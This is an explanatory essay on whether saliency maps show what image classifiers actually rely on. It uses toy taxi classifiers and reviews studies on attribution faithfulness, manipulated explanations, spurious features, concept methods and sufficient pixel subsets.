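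These errors would not usually produce high coverage of the bird. SHAP placed 31% of the saliency on the other 60% of the photo. If that saliency were evenly spread and a bird filled half of that area, about 15% of the total saliency would fall on the bird, too little to suggest that the network had learned the bird.

Photos without the alteration are more worrying. If only one class has a watermark, a network can assign the other label because the watermark is missing, and the only pixels that correspond to that reason are those where the watermark would have been. Zhou and colleagues found that the maps often showed a watermark's presence better than its absence, and they warn that maps may mislead people about the reason for a negative prediction. Saliency methods still produce a map for such a photo, and if the photo's most prominent feature is a bird, the map may well highlight the bird.

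### Changing the map without changing the predictions

Someone can also deliberately make a network produce misleading saliency maps. In any network where a single layer turns the last feature maps into scores, they can do this by adding two feature maps whose values are the same for every photo. The first has a response of 10 at the place they want highlighted and a weight of 1 for "taxi". The second has a response of 10 somewhere else and a weight of −1. The two contributions cancel, so every score is unchanged. If the other responses are much smaller, Grad-CAM computes a large positive value at the first place and a large negative value at the second. It sets negative values to zero, so only the first place is visible on the map.

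HiResCAM gives the same map. This doesn't contradict Draelos and Carin's proof, because the first place does contribute 10 to the sum. But no change to the photo can alter that contribution, so the score does not depend on the pixels there. A proof of how a network adds up a score therefore doesn't establish what the score depends on.

Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* that they could make Grad-CAM produce any map they wanted by changing a network's weights and architecture, while leaving the network's accuracy essentially unchanged. In another version of the attack, Grad-CAM produced normal maps unless the image contained a particular pattern, which triggered a false map.

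Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, trained existing networks, including ResNet50 and VGG19, a little further without changing their architecture. They added a penalty that depended on the saliency maps. This changed the maps radically across the whole validation set without hurting accuracy, and it also changed the maps from saliency methods that the penalty had not targeted. But a network's scores can change even when its accuracy doesn't. After further training, it can classify the same photos correctly for different reasons, so some of the new maps may have been partly right.

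Hundal and colleagues use a training term that rewards Grad-CAM saliency inside the object mask, which makes the map part of the loss. Training can lower that loss by making the network rely on the object, or by changing the map while the network still relies on much the same cue as before. High coverage is expected in both cases, so a high score is not evidence for one over the other. Hundal and colleagues' test with blacked-out pixels gives some reason to believe that training made the network rely on the object.

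### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a limit that applies beyond extreme cases such as deliberately altered networks. It covers saliency methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its values for all the features add up to the difference between the score for this input and a reference score, such as the score for a blank image. It is linear if its map for the sum of two models is the sum of their separate maps. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

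The theorem concerns one feature at a time, such as the brightness of one pixel. It applies to any saliency value for that pixel and any way the score could respond when the brightness changes by a limited amount from its present value. If the class of models is rich enough, it contains a model that responds in that way and for which every complete and linear method gives the pixel that saliency value.

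For example, suppose a classifier's only input is x, the yellowness of a car from 0 to 1. This car has x = 0.9 and a score of 0.8, and the reference has x = 0 and a score of 0.3. Completeness requires the saliency of x to be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The saliency depends only on the two end points, so it would be 0.5 whether the score was rising, falling or flat near x = 0.9.

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that a person who sees only the saliency can do no better than random guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the score. Every pixel of the taxi could therefore have high saliency even though a small change to any one of them would not change the score.

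The theorem proves that such models exist within a rich class. It doesn't establish whether or how often ordinary training produces them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes these models as complex functions with many linear pieces, a description that also fits ReLU networks. The theorem doesn't cover the input gradient or RISE, because neither is complete. The input gradient does give the local slope, which the theorem shows complete methods can miss. Sarpong and Commey's survey describes the result more broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

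*Sum-of-Parts* contains its own impossibility result, for much simpler functions with one group of correlated features. Saliency values assigned to single features cannot represent these functions correctly, but values assigned to whole groups can. This suggests that part of the difficulty comes from giving each pixel a separate number.

### What a saliency map can answer

In the one-input example, the saliency of 0.5 correctly measures only how much higher the score is for this car than for the reference. An occlusion map likewise measures only the effect of hiding one patch at a time. Both measurements are facts about the classifier, and none of the results above contradicts them, but they are not a complete account of which pixels the classifier uses.

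The central point of Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey is that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and a saliency map has meaning only relative to them. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also note that most attribution methods measure the effect of an intervention only under further assumptions, which researchers rarely state. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind a published map.

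A checklist makes a map easier to interpret, but researchers still have to test whether the method works on the kind of network and photo they are studying. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on networks that are guaranteed to use a known feature before analysing a real classifier. For the taxi classifier, a researcher could shuffle the labels so that the cars no longer predict them, make the street the only reliable cue, and train a second network on the modified data. If the second network's maps also covered the taxis, high coverage in the first network's maps would not be evidence that the first network used them.

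## Whether a location on the object identifies the feature

Suppose the taxi classifier's saliency maps pass such a dry run and are perfectly faithful, so that the score depends only on the salient pixels. The argument from coverage still needs its second premise, that salient pixels on the taxi mean the classifier is using the taxi. But a pixel on the taxi's door is part of a door, a yellow surface, a smooth texture and the side of a car. The map gives that pixel one number, which can be the same whichever of these the classifier responds to.

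### A faithful map of yellow paint

Let y(i, j) be the yellowness of the pixel in row i and column j, from 0 for no yellow to 1 for taxi yellow. A very simple classifier adds up the yellowness of all the pixels,

S = Σᵢⱼ y(i, j)

and outputs "taxi" if S is above 1,000. The derivative of S with respect to the yellowness of any pixel is 1. A gradient-times-input map multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value, which gives

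M(i, j) = 1 × y(i, j) = y(i, j)

Each pixel's value in the map is its yellowness. The map is as faithful as a map can be, because these values add up to the score and turning a pixel grey lowers the score by exactly that pixel's value.

Take a photo of 10,000 pixels in which a taxi occupies 2,000. Of these, 1,800 are fully yellow, the other 200 are windows and tyres, and nothing else in the photo is yellow. The salient set is then the 1,800 yellow pixels. GTC is 1,800/2,000, or 0.9, and SC is 1,800/1,800, or 1.0. For 1,800 pixels chosen at random, the expected values would be 0.18 and 0.2. The in-object share is 1.0 as well. Here is what the classifier does with other photos:

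| Photo | S | Output "taxi"? | Salient pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The yellow taxi | 1,800 | Yes | The taxi's bodywork |
| The same taxi painted blue | 0 | No | None |
| A yellow delivery van | 2,400 | Yes | The van's bodywork |
| A grey car in front of a yellow wall | 5,000 | Yes | The wall |

Only the wall would produce a low SC, and a researcher who computes coverage on correctly labelled taxis would never see that photo.

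Suppose also that the taxi photo is a night shot in which the 1,800 yellow pixels are the only bright ones. A second classifier adds up brightness instead of yellowness. On this photo, the two classifiers produce the same score and identical maps, so no calculation from the map can tell them apart. They give different scores only on a different photo, such as one of a white van.

Someone who looked at the map instead of just reading the score might wonder why it leaves out the windows and tyres. But Grad-CAM's coarse grid would probably blur over such gaps, and a classifier that used the car's shape might ignore the windows too. Photos with yellow things in the background are more useful. If SC stayed high with sunflowers behind the taxi, that would be evidence against the paint account. The premise fails most easily when the property occurs only on the object in all the photos tested.

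The gradients in the separate colour channels can also help identify the feature. A yellow pixel has high red and green values and a low blue value, so a classifier that responds to yellow tends to have positive derivatives for red and green and a negative one for blue. Simonyan and colleagues' input gradient map loses this information because it keeps only the largest absolute value of the three. Keeping the channels separate would help with colour, but not with texture or shape, which depend on many pixels together.

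### Texture, shape and colour

Real networks are more complicated than this, and researchers disagree about how much these networks rely on an object's texture rather than its shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos and other researchers gave convolutional networks images in which texture and shape conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The networks mostly chose the label matching the texture, while people mostly chose the one matching the shape. For years, many researchers treated this texture bias as established.

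Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to tests that force a network to choose between cues. A conflict picture shows which cue the network follows when the two disagree, but not how much it depends on each. Suppose a network can recognise 90% of cats from fur alone and 85% from outlines alone. It might classify every conflict picture by the fur, even though it would be almost as accurate using only outlines.

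Burgert and colleagues therefore suppressed shape, texture or colour in a controlled way and compared the effect on networks and people. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, which would include the curve of an ear or the edge of a wheel arch. Modern training methods and newer designs, including vision transformers (networks that process an image as a grid of patches), substantially reduced this reliance.

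The results also varied by field. Networks for everyday photos relied most on shape, while those for medical images relied more on colour and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. The paint account is therefore more plausible for some kinds of image than for others. But these are general tendencies, and a network that relies mainly on local shape could still recognise a particular class by its colour.

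Coverage scores could not have settled this dispute, because SC would be high whether the classifier relied on the cat's colour, texture or outline. Colour and fur texture occupy the same pixels. A sharp enough map might distinguish the outline from the fur, but on a small cat Grad-CAM's blocks of 16 by 16 pixels would merge the two. A classifier could also use local shape without using how the ears, legs and tail fit together, so relying on local shape is not the same as relying on the whole cat.

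### Things in front of the object

A salient region can lie within an object's outline or box and still belong to something else. Singla and Feizi found examples when they built Salient ImageNet, a set of 52,521 ImageNet photos with maps of core and spurious features. They examined five hidden units for each of 232 classes, which they chose mainly because networks did especially well or badly on them. Five online workers judged whether each of the 1,160 units responded to a feature that was part of the main object, and Singla and Feizi used the majority answer.

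The workers judged 160 units, spread over 93 classes, to be spurious. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five units were spurious. Singla and Feizi then extended each judgement to the 65 photos in the class's training set that activated the unit most strongly. To check this step, they showed workers, for each spurious unit, the five photos of the 65 that activated it most and the five that activated it least. For 152 of the 160 units, most workers said the maps highlighted the same feature in both groups.

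Some of the spurious features were in the background, such as the water around a duck. Others were in the foreground, and the examples come from the classes "jacamar" (a tropical bird), "potter's wheel", "desk", "wok" and "plate". To find out whether an ordinary ResNet-50 used them, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the highlighted region:

altered image = x + σ(z × m)

Here x is the original image, z is random noise, m is the map of the feature scaled from 0 to 1, and σ sets the strength of the noise. With σ at 0.25, the photos were still easy to recognise. Accuracy fell by 46 percentage points for woks, 32 for plates, 22 each for jacamars and potter's wheels, and 8 for desks.

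The spurious feature for plates was probably food, which Singla and Feizi name as a feature that "plate" shares with "ice cream". Food on a plate lies inside the object's bounding box, like the whippets in the shopping cart. A map that highlighted only the food would therefore have a high SC, and a high GTC too if the plate were full. Even an outline of the plate might not reveal the problem, because an annotator could reasonably draw it around the rim and so include the food.

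In one photo, a map covered both a cougar and some wires, so it did not show which the hidden unit responded to. Singla and Feizi resolved this with a "feature attack", which repeatedly changes the photo's pixels to raise the unit's value. The attack amplified the wires but not the cougar. The technique worked because their hidden units came from an adversarially trained network, one trained on images altered to fool it, and such networks tend to give clearer pictures than ordinary ones.

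The workers also saw these amplified pictures but were instructed to ignore them unless the highlighted region overlapped several objects. In their written reasons, "highlighted" appeared more than 1,200 times and "amplified" only 29 times. Most of the judgements therefore seem to be based on where the feature was.

All five workers said that one unit's feature for the ruffed grouse, a woodland bird, was part of the main object, but their explanations differed. Two said that the map highlighted the feathers, one mentioned the wing, one just said the bird, and one said that all the red parts were inside the object. A texture, a part and the whole bird are three different features, so agreement that the feature is on the bird doesn't establish which one it is. The other 1,000 units in Salient ImageNet count as core because of this kind of agreement.

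The type of feature may also affect the result of the noise test. The network's accuracy on the class "drake" was 95.4%. Noise on any of the spurious regions cut this by at least 41.5 points, but noise on core regions such as the bird's head cut it by at most 4.6 points. Singla and Feizi conclude that the network relies mostly on spurious features for this class. But light noise damages a fine texture, such as ripples on water, more than a large patch of colour. The small drop for the head could therefore mean that the network hardly uses the head, or that it uses something about the head that survives the noise, such as its green colour.

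### Looking for a cue that nobody suspects

Food on a plate is easy to recognise as a possible shortcut once somebody points it out. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people who do not know what to look for. Several of them had also worked on the sanity checks for saliency maps.

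They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify ten dog breeds from photos. In some training sets, they added a cue (a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class. They then confirmed that the networks used the cue by adding it to images from elsewhere. They called a network "spurious" if this switched more than 85% of the images to the cue's class, and "normal" if no cue switched more than 10%.

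Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation. They made saliency maps with the input gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the input gradient over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They used TCAV to measure the influence of named concepts. Finally, they ranked the training images by how much each one had influenced the network's answer. For the saliency maps, they defined three measures of similarity:

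| Measure | Maps compared | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Known spurious signal detection | Spurious network on an image with the cue, and a map of the cue alone | The map reveals the cue |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal networks on an image without the cue | Nothing looks wrong with the spurious network |
| False alarm | Normal and spurious networks on an image with the cue | A normal network looks spurious |

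They scored similarity with SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two images look. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

When the hospital tag was in the hand X-rays, the maps highlighted it. The detection score was between 0.65 and 0.67 for three of the methods and 0.81 for Guided Backpropagation. None of the four methods reliably showed that a network was using the background blur, even when the researchers knew about the blur. The methods also produced many false alarms. In the dog photos, maps for a normal network had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 to a map of the tag alone, although the network did not use the tag. Those maps were unfaithful, but even a faithful map would not identify the blur. If it highlighted the whole background, it would show where the cue was, but the reader would still have to guess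 that the cue was the blur and not the grass or the colour.

This blur was outside the object, so the study does not directly test a property such as yellow paint. But if the researchers had blurred the dogs, a faithful map would have highlighted the dogs, and the coverage scores would have been high.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. On hand X-rays without the tag, the maps from spurious and normal networks had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for every method except Guided Backpropagation, which had 0.75. By the paper's rule of thumb, most of the maps differed considerably. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown cue. One reason to accept that conclusion is that an engineer with a single network has no second map to compare, and the maps don't show a tag that isn't in the image.

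Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants saw the output of a dog breed classifier and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") how likely they were to recommend it for use. These are the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a spurious cue:

| Explanation | Not told about possible cues | Told about them |
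|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

With saliency maps, the median rating was 4 for normal classifiers and 3, the middle of the scale, for faulty ones. The maps had some effect, but people rejected the faulty classifiers only when they had both a warning and TCAV. With influential training images, the median was 3 for both normal and faulty classifiers.

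### A detector that reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable result by replacing the human reader with a trained detector. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, labelled by kind, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. The explainer divergence score is the detector's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

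The idea comes from information theory. The lowest average loss that any detector can reach, measured in bits, is

lowest loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if the two kinds of network produce exactly the same range of maps, and 1 if their maps never coincide. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy because their detectors were usually not good enough for the loss to be a reliable estimate of D.

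The images came from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes. The cue was a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or noise on every pixel. The noise is the closest to yellow paint, since it covers the shape as well as the background. The table gives the scores for Integrated Gradients maps. "Clean, other classes" means images without the cue, from classes other than the one the cue went with.

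| Cue | dSprites, all images | dSprites, clean, other classes | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, clean, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The detector could thus often tell from the map that a network relied on noise, a cue with no particular location.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier similarity measures. They made artificial maps of pure noise, which contained no information about the network. These maps still scored 0.97 on known signal detection and more than 0.99 on cause for concern. Their own detector scored 0.51 on them, close to guessing. A high similarity can therefore mean very little, at least on simple images.

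The two papers are nevertheless compatible because they address different questions. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person could find a cue in the maps, or whether comparing how two maps look could reveal it. Cardozo and colleagues asked whether the maps contain any information that separates the two kinds of network, and they note that people often cannot see it. Their detector also had a large advantage, since it learned from 140 networks whose reliance on that cue somebody had already established. Nobody told the detector what the cue looked like, but somebody had to know the cue to build the training set. Someone with a single taxi classifier and no idea that paint might matter could not train such a detector.

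The perfect scores on 3dshapes do not show that the maps pointed to the cue. On clean images from other classes, an ideal map would highlight the shape for both kinds of network. When Cardozo and colleagues simulated such maps for a simple task, the detector scored only 0.49 on the clean images. It scored 1.00 on real maps, so it must have used something else, perhaps a side effect of training on altered images. Such a side effect could help find faulty networks, but it would not show which feature they use.

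### Grouping similar maps

A researcher with thousands of saliency maps could also group similar maps and look for unusual groups. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) does the grouping by shrinking each map to a fixed size, turning it into a list of numbers and putting the most similar lists together. If some photos of a class had a tag in the corner and the network used it, the maps for those photos should form their own group.

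Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, tried SpRAy on recognising whether a person in a photo is wearing glasses. The calculation suggested nine groups, but when they plotted the maps, they saw a mostly continuous cloud. In the groups they inspected, the saliency was repeatedly around the glasses, but they could not tell whether this reflected the glasses or some other cue that goes with them.

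For comparison, the researchers used the image generator StyleGAN to create faces and change one visual property at a time. StyleGAN has thousands of internal settings, many of which control something recognisable, such as the eyebrows or the lighting. The researchers counted a setting as influential if changing it reduced the classifier's score for glasses by more than 40%. They then used a separate model that links images and text to check whether the change had affected the glasses, and counted the property as spurious if it had not.

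Of the influential properties counted, 65% were relevant to the task for a ResNet-50 and 41% for a vision transformer, although both networks were more than 99% accurate. The ResNet-50's leading spurious properties included clothing, eyebrow height and the style of the frames. The frames are part of the glasses and the eyebrows are right next to them, so a saliency map could mark these two cues correctly and still make it look as if the network had learned glasses.

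Chen and colleagues conclude that SpRAy fails especially when irrelevant features "co-occur with class semantics". This description covers more than cues that overlap the object, but overlap is the case where grouping maps is least likely to work. SpRAy compares maps position by position, and the yellowness and brightness classifiers have identical maps on the night photo, so SpRAy would always put those maps in the same group.

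The evidence is limited because Chen and colleagues tested their own version of SpRAy on one task and judged the groups by eye. Their alternative also has weaknesses, because StyleGAN's settings do not separate properties perfectly. A setting that changes the eyebrows may slightly alter the shading of the glasses, and the classifier could be responding to the shading.

### Adding what a feature is to where it is

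Concept-based explanations address the problem more directly by trying to identify what the network responds to, such as stripes or blue feathers. Some also show where in the image that feature occurs. If they work, a researcher can use the saliency map to find the location and the concept to tell whether the network is responding to the paint or the doors.

TCAV starts from examples that a person supplies. To test whether the taxi classifier uses yellow, a researcher collects pictures of yellow things and pictures of other things, and records the network's hidden values h for each. A simple linear classifier then finds the direction v that best separates the two sets. For a photo of a taxi,

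sensitivity to yellow = (gradient of S with respect to h) · v

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the sensitivity is positive, moving the hidden values slightly in the "yellow" direction raises the taxi score. The sensitivity to yellow is measured separately from the sensitivity to doors or roof signs, although correlated concepts can still be confused.

TCAV can test for yellow only if a researcher thinks to include it as a concept. Adebayo and colleagues ran TCAV on the hand X-rays with six concepts that a radiologist had annotated, such as the wrist and particular finger joints. When they left out the spurious cue, the scores for these concepts did not differ significantly between spurious and normal networks. When they included the cue as a concept, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. They also discuss ACE, which finds concepts automatically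 by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones. They expect ACE to find a tag, because a tag forms a segment, but not a blur.

Sparse autoencoders do not need a list of concepts in advance. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained them on the hidden values of two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. For each patch of an image, the network has a list of hidden values x. The autoencoder rewrites it as a much longer list f, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

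f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Vf + b

W, V, b and c are numbers that it learns, and x̂ is the rebuilt list. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The left term rewards an accurate copy, and the right term keeps most entries at zero, which is meant to make each entry correspond to one recognisable thing. For CLIP, f had 24,576 entries, 32 times as many as x. To find out what an entry stands for, a person looks at the image patches where it is largest.

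Stevens and colleagues then change an entry to see how the output changes. In their main example, CLIP had labelled a bird "blue jay". They selected its wing, and the autoencoder returned an entry that was also large for other patches with blue feathers. When they reduced this entry, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. This suggests that the wing's colour mattered. A saliency map on the wing could not have shown whether its colour or its shape did. In another example, they suppressed an entry for sand in DINOv2, and the network labelled the sandy patches as earth or water while the labels of the other patches stayed mostly the same.

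An entry's name is a person's guess, and a few images may mislead that person. Stevens and colleagues found an entry in DINOv2 that was active on several pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet photos that activated it most were of lamps. An entry named "blue feathers" might respond to blue alone, in which case it would also be active on a blue car. Checking this requires pictures of blue things without feathers and of feathers that aren't blue.

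Changing entries also cannot test a cue that the autoencoder failed to capture. The rebuilt list never matches x exactly, so Stevens and colleagues add back the error, x − x̂, unchanged after editing f. This keeps the edit precise, but it leaves any missed cue in the error. Suppressing an entry can also create hidden values that no photograph would produce, so the new prediction may differ from the one the network would give for a real bird with grey wings.

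Their evidence consists mostly of individual examples, and they acknowledge that finding a suitable entry still takes manual exploration. A person who selects the taxi's door might find an entry for yellow, suppress it and see that the classifier no longer outputs "taxi". If the prediction stayed the same, the person would have thousands of other entries to consider.

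## Whether covering every part means using the parts together

Suppose tests like these have ruled out the paint. The taxi classifier responds to the wheels, the windows, the lettering on the doors and the roof sign, and a faithful saliency map covers all four. The third premise of the argument from coverage is that a classifier whose map covers every part depends on all the parts and on how they fit together. This premise seems to fail for the any-part classifier, which never needs two parts at once.

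### Four classifiers with the same map

The table shows how four simple classifiers would score a hypothetical taxi made up of exactly those four parts, depending on how many are visible. Nothing else in the photo affects the score.

| Classifier | No parts | 1 part | 2 parts | 3 parts | 4 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A needs all four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B needs any one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
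| C needs at least two | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D averages the parts | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

Each classifier gives the whole taxi a score of 1 and an empty street a score of 0. A saliency map has to divide this difference among the parts, and Shapley values are a popular way to do so. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint venture among its members, and the SHAP family of saliency methods estimates them for classifiers. The calculation adds the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each part with the average change in the score when it arrives:

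φᵢ = average over all orders of [S(earlier parts and part i) − S(earlier parts)]

Four parts can be added in 24 orders. For A, the score changes only when the last part is added. Each part is last in 6 of the 24 orders, so its Shapley value is 6/24, or 1/4. For B, the score changes when the first part is added, and for C when the second is, so each part's value is again 1/4. For D, each part adds 1/4 in every order. Every part therefore has a Shapley value of 1/4 for all four classifiers.

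Two general properties of Shapley values lead to the same answer. Efficiency, called completeness in the impossibility theorems, means that the four values add up to 1 here. Symmetry means that parts with the same effect on the score get the same value, so the four values are equal. Each value must therefore be 1/4, and any other saliency method with these two properties produces the same map.

If each part has 500 pixels and its value is spread evenly over them, every pixel of the taxi has a saliency of 0.0005 and every other pixel has 0. Saliency coverage, ground truth coverage, IoU and the in-object share are then all 1.0 for all four classifiers. These maps contain no error, but a positive Shapley value means only that adding the part raises the score in at least one combination of parts.

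RISE does not satisfy efficiency, but its maps give the same coverage. If each part is visible in half of the masks, independently of the others, a part's importance is 0.125 for A, 1 for B, 0.875 for C and 0.625 for D, while the background's is 0.0625, 0.9375, 0.6875 and 0.5, respectively. In each case the four parts have equal importance, which is higher than the background's, so rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1 makes the maps identical.

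Removing any single part from the full photo lowers A's score by 1 and D's by 0.25, but doesn't change B's or C's. An occlusion map would therefore cover the whole taxi for A and D but be blank for B and C, even though B's and C's scores depend only on the taxi.

Scores on combinations of parts do distinguish the classifiers. With one part visible and then two, A scores 0 and 0, B scores 1 and 1, C scores 0 and 1, and D scores 0.25 and 0.5. Four parts have only 16 combinations, but a photo cut into 49 patches has about 563 trillion, so researchers have to search for informative ones.

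Even all 16 scores would not show whether a classifier's score depends on how the parts are arranged. Suppose a fifth classifier works like D but gives a score of 0 whenever the parts are out of place. Hiding a part leaves the others where they were, so this classifier and D have the same score for every combination. A researcher would have to move the parts to tell the two classifiers apart.

### How few pixels are enough

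Real networks can often classify a photo confidently from a small fraction of its pixels. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for sufficient input subsets, which are small sets of pixels that keep a network's confidence above a threshold when the average pixel value replaces all the other pixels. Their search masks one pixel at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowers the confidence least, and builds the subset from the pixels masked last.

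The first experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photos in ten classes. On average, less than 5% of a photo's pixels, or about 50, were enough for a network to classify it with 99% confidence. The next experiment tested how accurately networks trained on complete photos could classify test photos with only 5% of their pixels kept.

| Network | Complete photos | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
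|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

Four people shown only the selected 5% of each photo's pixels classified 19.2% of the photos correctly, compared with about 94% for people shown complete photos. Carter and colleagues call it "overinterpretation" when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person.

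The ImageNet experiments used a faster search that masks many pixels at each step. An Inception network needed an average of 9.1% of a photo's pixels to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels were often outside the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and on the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

These results are strong evidence that the networks, unlike A, do not need every part. They do not show that the networks ignore the other pixels, because the position of one sufficient subset is a poor guide to everything a network can use. For B, any one of the four parts is sufficient. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found that the two search methods picked sufficient subsets in different places. For ResNet20, many of the pixels were along the bottom edge of the photo only because of how the search broke ties.

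A few dozen scattered pixels look nothing like a photograph, so the networks' high confidence could be an artifact of unusual input. To check this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the selected 5% of pixels in each training photo. These networks classified test photos reduced in the same way with 92.5% to 95.0% accuracy, so the selected pixels carry class information that holds across the dataset.

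Some of that information may come from how the pixels were selected. The original network's confidence in its prediction determined which pixels were kept, so their positions could reveal the prediction even if their colours did not. New networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels reached only 50% to 54% accuracy. Other networks trained on complete photos also classified the selected subsets poorly. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, classified them with only 25.8% accuracy.

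The size of a subset might also indicate whether a prediction is reliable, but the evidence conflicts. Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for misclassified photos than for correctly classified ones. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) reports larger subsets for misclassified photos, and also reports that the size and position of the subsets differ between network designs.

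### One large set or several small ones

Finding one subset of a photo that is enough for a network to classify it doesn't show whether other subsets would also be enough. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) therefore searched for many subsets per photo in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*. They divided each photo into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and looked for minimal sufficient sets, which keep at least 90% of the original confidence when the rest of the photo is blurred and contain no smaller set that does.

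They then removed patches from each minimal set and counted the remaining combinations that kept at least half of the original confidence. They call these sub-explanations. Applied to the taxi's parts instead of patches, the two counts separate all four classifiers:

| Classifier | Minimal sets | Parts per set | Sub-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needs all four | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| B needs any one | 4 | 1 | 0 |
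| C needs at least two | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| D averages the parts | 1 | 4 | 10 |

D's ten sub-explanations are the four combinations of three parts, which score 0.75, and the six combinations of two parts, which score 0.5.

Jiang and colleagues applied the method to 13 networks and 5,000 ImageNet photos. The table gives average results for seven of the networks.

| Network | Minimal sets per photo | Patches per set | Sub-explanations per photo |
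|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

VGG19, the ResNets and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, though ConvNeXt borrows design ideas from transformers. Swin and DeiT are transformers, and the distilled version of DeiT learned partly by imitating a convolutional network.

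None of these networks resembles A, because six to eight of the 49 patches nearly restore the original confidence. Jiang and colleagues call the conventional networks "disjunctive". Any of several small sets of patches is enough to make such a network confident, but its confidence falls quickly when a set loses patches, much as C's score drops to 0 when only one part is left. The researchers call ConvNeXt and the non-distilled transformers "compositional". These networks are closer to D, since removing a patch usually lowers their confidence only a little.

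Networks with larger sets of patches will tend to have more sub-explanations, because a set of eight patches contains 254 smaller combinations and a set of six contains only 62. But ConvNeXt has 18 times as many sub-explanations as ResNet50 even though its sets are smaller, so size cannot explain its result. The minimal sets for a photo can overlap, so ten sets do not amount to ten independent ways to recognise the object. Jiang and colleagues add that the networks' results are averages, and that any of the networks can behave either way on a particular photo.

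They traced much of the difference to normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network. Batch normalisation rescales each feature map separately, while layer normalisation rescales the feature maps together. In a version of ConvNeXt with smaller filters, switching from layer to batch normalisation cut the number of sub-explanations from 3,090 to 673. In a similar version of Swin, the same switch cut the number from 4,276 to 943. Neither network became less accurate on ImageNet, so one could not tell from accuracy that they now combined their evidence differently.

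### Networks that ignore arrangement

In all of these experiments, the visible patches stayed in their original places. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks, named BagNets, for which the places of the patches make no difference. They took the ResNet-50 design and replaced most of its filters of 3 by 3 positions with filters of a single position. Each response in the last grid then depends on a small square of the photo, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network calculates how strongly each square supports a class and averages the results:

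S = (1/n) Σₖ e(square k)

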